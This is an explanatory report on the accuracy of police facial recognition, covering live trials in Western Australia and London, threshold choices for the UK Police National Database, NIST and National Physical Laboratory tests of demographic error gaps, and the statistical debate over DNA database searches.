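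Police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition that ended on 31 October 2026. According to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments and gave 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force divides the nine errors by the number of faces scanned and reports an error rate of 0.00065%. Dividing them by alerts gives 3.1%, almost 5,000 times as much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) notes that Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the force calculated its rate. But the larger figure is also low, since about 97% of the alerts were right if the force listed every incorrect one.

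By contrast, the British Transport Police's trial on London's railways had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | 1% or less |
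| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The railway trial and the Metropolitan Police have the same error rate per face. One alert is too few to estimate precision, but the comparison shows that an error rate per face is a poor guide to precision. A low error rate is also no evidence that a system is useful. The railway trial cost £320,000, according to Liang, and did not lead directly to any arrests.

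Precision was high in Western Australia because the false alert rate, about one in 153,000 faces, was far below the base rate. If the system recognised 89% of listed people, the figure in the British government's factsheet, then the 283 correct alerts would mean that about 318 listed people passed the cameras, or one face in 4,300. The base rate varies by place. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and gave only 15 alerts, less than a third of the rate elsewhere in the trial. If false alerts occur at the same rate everywhere, one or two of those 15 alerts (about 10%) were probably false, compared with under 3% in the other deployments.

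These low counts are good evidence that false alerts are rare at the settings the two forces use. The number of faces scanned is large, and an officer a few metres away can usually check an alert within minutes, so errors tend to come to light. London had ten false alerts. At the government's worst-case rate of one per 6,000 faces for a watchlist of 10,000 images, three million faces would have produced 500, or about 50 if the watchlists were a tenth of that size.

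Chance cannot explain such a gap. A count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of roughly four to 17 in a trial of the same size, so the true rate in Western Australia is probably between one in 81,000 faces and one in 336,000. Small trials support weaker conclusions. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that immigration enforcement cameras at the port of Holyhead in Wales scanned about 7,500 faces in November 2025 and gave no false alerts. The target was a false alert rate of 0.1%, or seven or eight false alerts, so the result suggests that the system met it. But a system with a false alert rate of one in 7,500, twenty times that of Western Australia, would have had a better than one-in-three chance of giving none.

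The false-alert rates also depend on the size of the watchlist, since a longer list would produce more false alerts. Western Australia's list held more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*. If the list had one image of each person, nine false alerts in 1.38 million faces would be one in about 600 million comparisons.

None of these counts includes misses. Western Australia's force describes its threshold as conservative, which makes misses more likely. If the system recognised 89% of listed people, as the factsheet reports, it missed about 35 during the trial, and more if the street cameras performed worse than the test. Nobody stops a person the system failed to recognise, so misses are not discovered on the spot as false alerts are.

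A correct alert means that the system recognised someone on the list, who may not have been wanted for any crime. Western Australia's police force reports 122 arrests and, separately, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, and ten people whose welfare they checked. The registered sex offenders make up more than half of these identifications. Even if nobody appears in two categories, these figures and the nine incorrect alerts account for only 287 of the 292 alerts, so at least five have no stated outcome.

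False alerts counted by group are also hard to interpret without a denominator. Eight of London's ten false alerts were for black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. How surprising eight in ten is depends on the share of scanned faces that belonged to black people. If the share was half, and the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for black people about 5% of the time. If it was a quarter, the chance would be about one in 2,400. The police cannot recover the actual share because they have deleted the faces, so the ten alerts could be either strong or weak evidence of a disparity.

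### The threshold that British police raised and lowered again

Searches of the Police National Database lack the quick check that a street stop provides. A candidate may live at the other end of the country from the crime, and an investigator may take weeks to find out whether the match was right, or may never find out. The 2024 dispute over the database's threshold is an example of an organisation having to choose a setting without that information.

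In March 2024, the National Physical Laboratory told the Home Office that its first findings from testing the database's Cognitec algorithm suggested possible bias, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to a question in Parliament. The algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong candidates when the probe image showed a woman, a black person or someone aged 40 or under. These differences were much smaller at the higher threshold that the police chiefs' council ordered in September, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%.

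The forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, which also describe significant harm to operations. According to Jones, ministers first heard of the bias in October, the month the council reversed the change.

The public learned of it more than a year later, when the Home Office published the test results in December 2025 and the documents about the threshold came out within days. Nobody had told the data protection regulator either, which ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls "disappointing" given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology was only useful if its users accepted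 the bias.

The council's two percentages are not enough to determine who was right. Each is the share of searches that return a match, which is the denominator of the precision formula, b × TPIR + (1 − b) × FPIR. Many combinations of base rate, TPIR and FPIR give 56%, and many give 14%. The table gives two invented examples, each for 10,000 searches, that fit the council's percentages exactly.

| | Mostly strangers removed | Mostly true leads lost |
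|---|---|---|
| Searches for an enrolled person | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Lower threshold: right / wrong matches | 1,425 / 4,175 | 5,400 / 200 |
| Higher threshold: right / wrong matches | 1,350 / 50 | 1,390 / 10 |
| Precision at the lower threshold | 25% | 96% |
| Precision at the higher threshold | 96% | 99% |

In the first example, the higher threshold removes 4,125 false leads but only 75 true ones, so reversing the change was a serious mistake. In the second, it removes 190 false leads and more than 4,000 true ones, so the police forces had good reason to complain. An investigator would see the number of matches fall sharply in both examples.

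The laboratory's results support the first example. At the strictest setting in its published table, 0.90, the algorithm still found 91.9% of enrolled people. If it did as well on police images, and the council's higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90, then a match rate of 14% means that at most about 15% of searches were for someone enrolled. At the lower threshold, 56% of searches returned a potential match. Searches for enrolled people could account for only 15 of those 56 percentage points, so the other 41, nearly three quarters of the searches that returned a potential match, would have returned only strangers.

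But the laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp. With blurred street images, a stricter threshold could have discarded many more correct candidates than the test suggests. The forces' complaint is some evidence that this happened, though they would have made the same complaint about getting fewer leads whether or not the lost leads were useful.

The Home Office defends the lower threshold in its *Summary* of the test by saying that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every candidate. If that review catches nearly all the errors, extra false candidates mainly take up staff time, while a lost true lead may leave a crime unsolved. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

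The police could have measured the effect of a stricter threshold without changing the setting, because the results at a low threshold include every candidate who would score above a higher one. If forces had recorded each candidate's score and later established whether it was the right person, they could have counted how many correct and false candidates any stricter setting would remove. They would have needed evidence other than the face match, such as fingerprints or an alibi, to establish this.

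Such records would give the precision at each threshold, but not the share of enrolled people whom the search missed at both thresholds. To estimate that share, the police would need to check which searches that returned nobody, or only the wrong people, came from cases they later solved by other means. If the offender had a custody photograph on file at the time of the search, the search was a miss. Solved cases are not typical of all cases, so forces could also submit street-quality images of people known to be enrolled and count how often the system finds them.

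More recent figures have the same gap. In the year to March 2026, British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, meaning searches of images taken earlier, and 74% returned at least one possible match. *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (Candelario, 2026), an article for the software company CaraComp, takes these numbers from the police inspectorate for England and Wales. If 90% of the roughly 216,000 searches with a match found the right person, about 22,000 returned only the wrong people. If the share was 40%, that number rises to about 129,000.

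Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, by contrast, reports that only 2% of police face searches in Scotland had returned a potential match. Scottish police may be missing most of the people they look for, which would fit the headline's explanation of poor images. A force with a 74% match rate may have better images, have more of the people it seeks enrolled, or use a system that returns more strangers as matches, so the rates alone don't show that it identifies 37 times as many offenders per search.

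### What a bare count omits

An early police announcement in Wales shows how a true statement can mislead. In 2018 South Wales Police said that face recognition had produced 2,000 positive matches and 450 arrests in nine months. According to thevergetoday's *South Wales police automated facial recognition false positives privacy security*, the force's own records of camera scans at 15 events listed 2,685 alerts, of which 234 were correct. At the 2017 Champions League football final, which drew an enormous crowd, 173 of 2,470 alerts were correct, or 7%, compared with 28% over the other 14 events. The final accounted for most of the false alerts. The 2,000 matches evidently included something besides these alerts, perhaps searches of stored images, but readers could not tell from the announcement what else was counted or how many matches had been false.

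Suppose another force announces 1,000 matches from database searches but doesn't say how many searches it ran. Every match could be wrong. At an FPIR of 2%, 50,000 searches for people who were not in the database would produce 1,000 false matches. If the force ran 2,000 searches and half were for people who were in it, nearly all of its matches could be right.

The size of the database and the threshold matter because the force can change both. A larger database or a lower threshold produces more matches, but an announcement of record results doesn't show whether most of the additional matches are right. A reader who knows both settings still doesn't know the base rate, which depends on the cases that officers choose to submit. A force that searches only for suspected repeat offenders will have a higher precision than one that searches every doorbell image, even with identical software.

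A count of matches may also be much larger than the number of people matched. If a shoplifter appears on 40 cameras and the police search each image, one correctly identified person contributes 40 matches. A false match will probably repeat too if a detective searches the same image again next month, because neither photograph has changed. The second match then looks like independent confirmation but adds no evidence.

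A police force has to confirm its matches to learn how many were right, and an arrest is weak confirmation if the match was the reason for it. In live scanning, officers can compare the person in front of them with the record and check documents or fingerprints. After a database search, officers may arrest someone because the software picked them out, so a count of correct matches based on arrests may include false ones. A charge or conviction is better confirmation if it rests on evidence other than the face match.

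Many matches are never checked. Suppose the force followed up 400 of its 1,000 matches, found that 380 were right, and dropped the other 600 because the cases were minor or the officers were busy. It could truthfully report that 95% of the matches it checked were correct. The share of all 1,000 that were correct could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. It is probably below 95%, since investigators tend to pursue the candidates who look most promising. The force could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the 600.

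That requires a record of each search, but the inspectorate found that British police were not always logging their retrospective searches, as Candelario reports. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny. A force that does not record searches using such images cannot work out how much they contribute to its false matches.

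## Do published test figures hold in real use, and for everyone?

A police force that does not record its own searches has to take its error rates from laboratory tests. NIST runs the best-known tests of face searches. Grother explains that any developer can submit an algorithm free of charge, and that NIST runs it on photographs the developer never sees. The results are therefore trustworthy for the photographs and databases that NIST uses, but police searches often involve worse photographs.

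### How NIST tests a search

NIST runs both mated and non-mated searches with each algorithm, according to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). A developer could eliminate misses by setting a very low threshold, so NIST compares algorithms at the same FPIR. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* gives this rate as 0.003, or three false positives per thousand non-mated searches. NIST ran 331,254 non-mated searches in its test with police photographs, so only about 994 of them can reach the threshold. With 12 million people in the database, an FPIR of 0.003 implies an FMR of about one in four billion comparisons, 4,000 times stricter than the rate Apple gives for unlocking a phone.

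In March 2023, the best algorithm missed 0.12% of enrolled people, or about one in 830, at this setting in a database of 12 million. The figure comes from *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing developers.

The leading algorithms of 2026 are presumably at least as good. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of identity systems, announced in August that its algorithm had come first in all of NIST's police-photograph tests, including the one with 12 million people. In the test that compares visa photographs with border photographs, the company cut its errors by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. The announcement contains no error rates, so a 40% cut could be a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. The rankings also don't show how far ahead the algorithm is.

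NIST publishes one accuracy table for searches with a threshold and another for searches without one. It recommends the second for police investigations in which people review the most similar candidates. That table shows how often the right person comes first, but it has no false positive rate, because a search without a threshold returns a list of strangers whenever the person sought is not in the database. A detective who works from a fixed-length list therefore has no published figure for the risk that someone on it will be falsely matched.

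An agency that does use a threshold cannot assume it will get NIST's FPIR. NIST finds the threshold after running hundreds of thousands of searches whose answers it knows. An agency has to choose its threshold beforehand, and the same threshold may produce a different FPIR with the agency's own photographs and database. The algorithm's best trade-off on NIST's photographs was a miss rate of 0.12% at an FPIR of 0.3%, which an installed system may not achieve.

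### What the best algorithms can do

In a June 2026 talk, Grother said that a face recognition search "will succeed 100% of the time" under five conditions: the algorithm is a recent, leading one; the person is in the database; the stored photograph is not more than a certain number of years old; nobody has manipulated the image; and its quality problems are limited. Grother did not specify the maximum age of the photograph. He also listed exceptions, including twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences.

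A demonstration with photographs of Grother supports much of this. The database held one portrait of him from 2004 and photographs of 12 million other people. In searches with 15 algorithms from around 2023, his portrait ranked first with a high score when the search photograph showed him in sunglasses, in shadow, or with his head turned by 50 or 60 degrees. Grother repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten algorithms, and the successful photographs included a full profile and one with his head tilted by 55 degrees.

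Three photographs were still hard to match in 2026. For one, the correct portrait ranked first but had a weak score. For another, only one algorithm found the correct portrait, and it ranked 15th. For the last, the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates. Photographs of one man can't establish an error rate, but they show that sunglasses or a turned head no longer rule out a match. The demonstration included no searches for people who weren't in the database, so it provides evidence only about missed matches, not false ones.

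Many systems in use do not meet the condition that the algorithm be recent. Grother shows steady improvement in one developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 and warns agencies about the risk of keeping old ones. If a buyer runs software from several years ago, this year's NIST results are for a different product.

### Why poor photographs cause false matches as well as misses

NIST cautioned in 2020 that the low error rates in its police-photograph tests come mostly from excellent portraits, taken by an attendant with the subject's cooperation. Image quality mattered even in these tests. NIST (2019) found that when the person was in the database of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank them first in only about 0.1% of searches. But for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to tell true matches from false ones.

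Engineers use the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which an algorithm should work. Grother's example allows the head to lean sideways by up to 8 degrees and to turn or nod by up to 5. It also limits blur, shadow, low resolution, compression and anything that covers the face. Images from a security camera high on a shop wall will often fall outside several of these limits.

A poor photograph causes misses because blur removes details that distinguish one face from another, which lowers the right person's score. It can also match a stranger, because the network produces a template for any image, however little the image contains. When the details have gone, the template can only reflect what is left, such as the outline of the head, the lighting and the blur itself, and many people's photographs may share these. Grother's image of 32 by 24 pixels, which scored high against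 a photograph of somebody else, has 768 pixels. A network that takes a picture of 112 by 112 needs 12,544, so more than nine tenths of the pixels it analyses are ones the software added when it enlarged the image.

Turning the head has a similar effect. In Grother's plots, both the miss rate and the false match rate rise as the face turns away from the camera. Raising the threshold offsets the increase in false matches but causes even more misses.

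The 2023 study *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* found the same problem in searches of a database of good photographs. Blurring the probe or reducing its resolution significantly increased the FPIR. With such probes, accuracy differed much more between men and women than between African-American and white people.

This can sharply reduce precision. Suppose a system searching with sharp photographs finds 99% of enrolled people and has an FPIR of 0.3%. If one search in ten is for someone in the database, about 97% of its matches are right. Suppose blurred photographs then lower that TPIR to 60% and multiply the FMR by ten, which raises the FPIR to about 3%. Precision falls to 69%, even though the software, threshold, database and base rate are unchanged. The figures for blurred photographs are invented, and an agency would have to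 measure its own, but the direction of the change follows from the experiments.

NIST's figures also stop applying in databases much larger than 12 million people. NIST's setting implies an FMR of one in four billion, which would give searches of 100 million people an FPIR of about 2.5% instead of 0.3%. Raising the threshold enough to bring the FPIR back to 0.3% would make searches miss more than the 0.12% of people they missed in 2023.

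### The test of the British police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of the Cognitec algorithm is closer to police practice than NIST's, because it used the police's own algorithm and mostly custody photographs. But its probes were easier to match than street images. The laboratory used posed police-style portraits, photographs from a phone and a digital camera, and selfies, all with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. The photographers retook most pictures if they were blurred or the person's eyes were closed. Volunteers could wear sunglasses and sunhats except in the police-style portraits, but the laboratory does not report how many did.

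Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the probe in the remaining one. All the volunteers' photographs dated from 2022, so the test hardly measured the effect of ageing, which Grother lists among the main remaining causes of error.

Unlike investigators, the testers could also check a result that looked anomalous against the known answer. They marked the eyes by hand in 28 probes and searched again, in some cases because the software had matched a small face in the background. An investigator who gets a wrong candidate may have no sign that the software used the wrong face in the probe.

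With a threshold, results differed greatly between groups:

| Person in the probe | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 90.5% |

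At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The algorithm itself was worse at telling some people apart. Unequal numbers in the database cannot explain the difference, because the laboratory had selected about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group. Each search therefore had a similar number of people of the same sex and ethnic group who could be matched by mistake. The FPIR was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

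The apparent size of the gap depends on the threshold. The false positive rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people at a threshold of 0.80, ten times at 0.75 and four times at 0.70. The figure of 140 is also uncertain, because the 0.04% rate for white people has a standard error (its likely sampling error) of another 0.04 percentage points. That is the error one would see if a single white volunteer had caused all the false positives in that group. One or two more such volunteers would have cut the ratio to a half or a third of 140.

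The difference is real, since chance would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests. But its exact size is uncertain because the test had few volunteers. The 3,914 non-mated searches used about ten photographs of each volunteer, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will probably do so in others. The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%.

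At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the algorithm missed some groups more often than others. It found 98% of enrolled Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. It missed one Black man in six, although Black men had hardly any false positives at 0.80. No threshold tested both eliminated false positives and found all groups equally often, though at 0.85 the remaining differences in FPIR were not statistically significant.

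### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The Police National Database has about a hundred times as many images as the test database and is unlikely to contain equal numbers of each group. Both differences affect the number of false candidates in a search, which depends mainly on how many people from the probe's own group are in the database.

Arrest figures give a rough idea of how a realistic demographic mix would affect false matches. Of the arrests the laboratory lists for the three ethnic groups, about 69% were of white men, 13% of white women, 9% of Black men, 7% of Asian men, 1% of Black women and under 1% of Asian women. The next table applies these proportions to 19 million images and multiplies each group's FPIR at 0.80 by the increase in that group's images.

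| Person in the probe | FPIR in the test, with 30,000 images of the group | Images of the group among 19 million | Wrong candidates expected per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 130,000 | 0.1 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.37 million | 2.4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 190,000 | 0.6 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.6 million | 0.2 |
| White women | 0.1% | 2.5 million | 0.1 |
| White men | under 0.05% | 13 million | 0 to 0.2 |

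Black women had the highest rate in the test. In this larger database, a search for an Asian man would return about four times as many wrong candidates as a search for a Black woman, because the number of Asian men has grown 46-fold and the number of Black women only sixfold. White men had no measurable problem in the test, but here they could have about as many wrong candidates as Black men, because even a tiny error rate can produce many errors across 13 million images.

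These figures illustrate how the order can change, but they are poor forecasts of what police see. The rate for Asian men is based on 45 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. A few error-prone probes may account for many of the wrong candidates, in which case fewer searches would be affected than the averages suggest. The police threshold is not public, and street images would raise the rates. Even so, readers cannot apply the test's 9.9% and 0.04% to the national database, or assume that the group with the worst test result also has the worst result in use.

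### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) repeated the test, with the same photographs and number of searches, on the algorithm the Home Office has chosen for its new matching service. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. At any threshold between the two, the algorithm found every enrolled person and returned no strangers, whatever the person's sex, age or ethnic group.

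Differences between groups appear at lower thresholds, but they are smaller than Cognitec's. The table compares the two algorithms at settings with a similar overall FPIR.

| Person in the probe | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
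| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The laboratory found no statistically significant differences for Idemia at this setting, and it treats differences that are not significant as equitable. That criterion is weak in a test with 401 volunteers. Black women's rate was more than three times white women's, and a larger test might well show that the gap is real. The gap is less of a concern for Idemia than it would be for Cognitec, because nobody needs to run Idemia at such a low threshold when the photographs are good.

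A perfect score against 180,000 images may not hold against 19 million, but the laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate. Raising the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343 cut the FPIR from 10% to 1%, so a tenfold reduction took about 480 points. If that pattern holds, a database a hundred times larger would need another 960 points, and a threshold of about 3,300 would keep the FPIR near 1%. Every correct match in the test scored well above 3,300. The replacement should therefore work well at national scale with sharp, recent photographs, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements and ignores differences in the database's make-up.

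Twins remain a problem. One pair of identical twins took part in both tests, and neither algorithm mistakenly ranked one twin above the other. But the twins' scores against each other were in the range of correct matches, and the laboratory left these comparisons out of its false positive rates.

The quality of real probes is also uncertain. A blurred image of an enrolled person may score below 3,300, and neither test included enough poor images to show how often this happens. The laboratory notes that image quality can shift the scores of both correct and wrong matches, and that an operator may have to adjust the threshold for each use.

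The Home Office has said that police forces can roll out a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm from 2027. Judging by its public statements, searches of the Police National Database therefore still use Cognitec, a year after the laboratory published far better results for the replacement.

NIST's results confirm that the gap in error rates between groups varies by algorithm. Its demographic test searches 858,098 visa-style photographs against border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions. NIST uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. With one algorithm, the FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. With another, no region's FPIR was more than three times the East European rate.

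The database has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If false matches mostly happen within a group, the difference in group size explains only a factor of 3.4, and the first algorithm must have been some 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two East European women. A threefold difference could come from group size alone. In another of NIST's examples, West African women had an FPIR about 19 times that of East European women, although the database has only 10,675 West African women. Adjusted for group size, the difference per comparison is about 50-fold. NIST warns that, for this reason, its FPIR table cannot be applied to other databases.

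Comparing single pairs avoids the problem of group size. Grother reports one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold that should give one false match in about 33,000 pairs. The actual rate was one in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and one in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana. For pairs from different continents, it was often one in a million or lower. An operator cannot easily correct this with a separate threshold for each group, because the software usually cannot reliably identify which group the person in the probe belongs to.

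### Who bears the error

A false match in a police database search wrongly identifies an enrolled person who resembles the one in the probe. Only people in the database can be falsely matched, so these errors affect people the police have arrested before, including people who were never convicted.

The FPIR for Black women is the chance that a search for a Black woman returns a stranger. The risk that a search wrongly returns an enrolled Black woman also depends on how often the police search for people who look like her, so a fair error rate would have to take that into account. The National Physical Laboratory calculated this risk for Cognitec by recording who the wrong candidates were, then giving more weight to probes from the groups that police arrest more often.

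The table shows the result for the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70. The shares of searches come from the arrest figures.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Because each group had about the same number of images in the database, the last column also compares the risk to individual people. An Asian man in the database was nearly as likely as a white man to be the wrong top candidate, although the police in this example searched for white men almost ten times as often. The algorithm confuses Black women far more often than white men, but so few of the searches were for Black women that a Black woman's risk was about a third of a white man's. If the police searched equally often for all six groups,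 Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men 4%.

The laboratory concludes that the choice of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. Its figures support that for Black women, whose share of wrong candidates falls from 37% to 9%. The bias matters more for Asian men, who make up 27% of wrong candidates although only 7% of the searches are of Asian men. In a real database, most wrong candidates at this threshold would probably be white men because most of the images would be of white men, but that would not lower the risk to any one Asian man.

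A threshold lowers the risk of a false match for every group but makes that risk less equal. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, 20 of every 100 wrong top candidates were Black women and 13 were white men. At a threshold of 0.70, 34 of every 100 non-mated searches returned anyone. Of those 34, about 13 returned a Black woman first and about one returned a white man. The threshold therefore removed nearly all of the false matches to white men and about a third of those to Black women. A force could make the threshold look harmful to Black women by publishing only each group's share of false matches, or hide how unequally it helps by publishing only the totals.

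A miss, by contrast, benefits the offender whom the software fails to find, as NIST notes, and harms victims and the public. It also benefits someone who has been refused a visa and applies again under another name. If the software misses Black men more often, as Cognitec did at 0.90, crimes by Black men are somewhat more likely to go unsolved, including those whose victims are also Black.

When an officer photographs someone in the street and immediately searches for the face, a false match can directly harm the person photographed. The officer may detain them on the spot or question them about someone else's record. The person whose record it is may also be affected if the officer records the encounter under their name, since the report would place them somewhere they have never been.

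## Does finding a suspect by searching a DNA database weaken the match?

A face search returns a similarity score that means little outside the algorithm that produced it. A DNA match is easier to interpret because laboratories can estimate the random match probability, p, which is the chance that a random unrelated person has the same DNA profile as the crime sample. Suppose p is one in a million. If detectives already suspect a man, test only him and find that he matches, they have strong evidence that the DNA is his. Now suppose nobody suspected him until the police searched a database of 300,000 profiles and his was the only match. A search of that size could easily have found somebody by coincidence, so perhaps the match is weaker evidence.

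Statisticians and lawyers have argued since the early 1990s about whether finding a suspect through a database search weakens a DNA match. One camp considers the match 300,000 times weaker, while the other considers it slightly stronger. Both camps' arithmetic is correct, and both arrive at the same probability that the DNA is the suspect's.

### The two council reports

The US National Research Council took up the problem twice. In 1992 its committee warned that a search "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses" (quoted in Donnelly and Friedman, 1999, *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*). If one person in 10,000 has a certain profile, a search of 1,000 innocent people has about a 10% chance of finding it. The committee wanted the police to use a database match only as a reason to take a blood sample from the suspect. The laboratory would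 then compare that sample with the crime sample at loci the search had not used, and the jury would hear only the statistics for those loci.

In an example from Donnelly and Friedman, a search of 100,000 profiles finds one match, at loci where the random match probability is one in 10 million. The man it identifies also matches at new loci, where the probability is one in a million. Together, the two tests give a probability of one in 10 trillion, but under the 1992 rule the expert may tell the jury only about the one-in-a-million figure.

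The rule removes the effect of the search, because the new loci weren't used to find the man. But the crime sample may be too small or too degraded for a second test. A laboratory could hold some good loci in reserve, but then every search would use fewer loci and find more people by coincidence. The rule also keeps the first result from the jury, although that result is evidence too. Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, point out that courts don't usually treat fingerprints or photographs this way. If the police find a suspect by searching a fingerprint file, the jury can still hear about the fingerprint.

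In a training course that is now archived, NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, gave a different reason for ignoring the search. It argued that the final calculation is a one-on-one comparison, because after a database hit the police take a new sample from the suspect and compare it with the crime sample. This argument doesn't work if the laboratory tests the same loci again, because a suspect who matched by coincidence the first time will match again. The new sample can show that the database held a profile under the wrong name, but the laboratory has to test additional loci to detect a coincidental match.

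A second committee's 1996 report dropped the demand for new loci. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, the report's chapter on interpreting matches, covers how to adjust the statistics after a search. The committee's rule was to multiply p by n, the number of people in the database, which turns one in a million into 0.3 in the example at the start. The product np is slightly more than the chance that a search finds somebody when the true source is not in the database. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula that gives the FPIR of a face search, and is 26% in this example.

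The committee also gave a version of the rule for likelihood ratios. When the police test a single suspect, the likelihood ratio is 1/p, or a million in this example, because he is certain to match if the DNA is his and has a one in a million chance of matching if it isn't. The committee divided this by n to get 1/(np), or 3.3.

Anders Stockmarr, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, defended that ratio in 1999. Donnelly and Friedman note that he rejected the committee's other argument, about how often searches find somebody by coincidence. His own argument starts from the classical statistical principle that a researcher should state a hypothesis before looking at the data that will test it. Before the search, nobody had any reason to name this particular man, but the police could have hypothesized that the source of the DNA was in the database. If so, the source is certain to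 match. If not, each of the n people in the database has a chance p of matching by coincidence. Comparing the two cases gives 1/(np).

### Why a search could make the match stronger

Balding and Donnelly object that the court has to decide whether one particular man left the DNA. If he did, he is certain to match, and if he didn't, he matches with probability p. Testing other people doesn't change either probability. But the search also rules out the 299,999 other people who didn't match, barring a laboratory mistake, which makes him more likely to be the source.

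*A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) begins with a crime on an island where 1% of people have the same DNA profile as the crime sample. Suppose the island has 101 inhabitants, all equally likely to have left the DNA, and the police test one of them and find a match. On average, one of the other 100 would match too, so the chance that he is the source is 50%. If the police then test 50 of the others and none matches, the average number of matches expected among the remaining 50 is one half, and the chance that he is the source rises to 67%. If they test everybody and nobody else matches, he is certainly the source.

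Multiplying by n instead makes the match look weaker with every person the search rules out. Balding and Donnelly imagine a database of everyone on earth in which exactly one person matches. That person must be the source, yet by the committee's reasoning the match would be worthless, because a search of everyone is bound to find somebody. The 1996 committee accepted that searching a whole population gives a definitive answer, but it did not explain how to adjust its rule for databases that cover a large part of a population.

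Strangely, the rule also gives defence lawyers a reason to ask for more searches. If the police test a suspect and he matches, his lawyer could ask them to search every available database as well. If the search finds nobody else, the lawyer could argue that the match is now hundreds of thousands of times weaker.

Donnelly and Friedman describe a case in which a match seems to point to innocence. If n is larger than 1/p, the ratio 1/(np) is below 1, so a single match counts against the hypothesis that the source is in the database. This can happen when a degraded sample yields only part of a profile. Suppose that p is one in 100,000, that the database holds 300,000 people, and that 20 million people could have left the DNA. The search should find about three people by coincidence, plus the source if he is in the database. If it finds only one person, the probability that the source is in the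 database falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. But the probability that the man who matched is the source rises from one in 20 million to one in 198, so the match is still evidence that he left the DNA.

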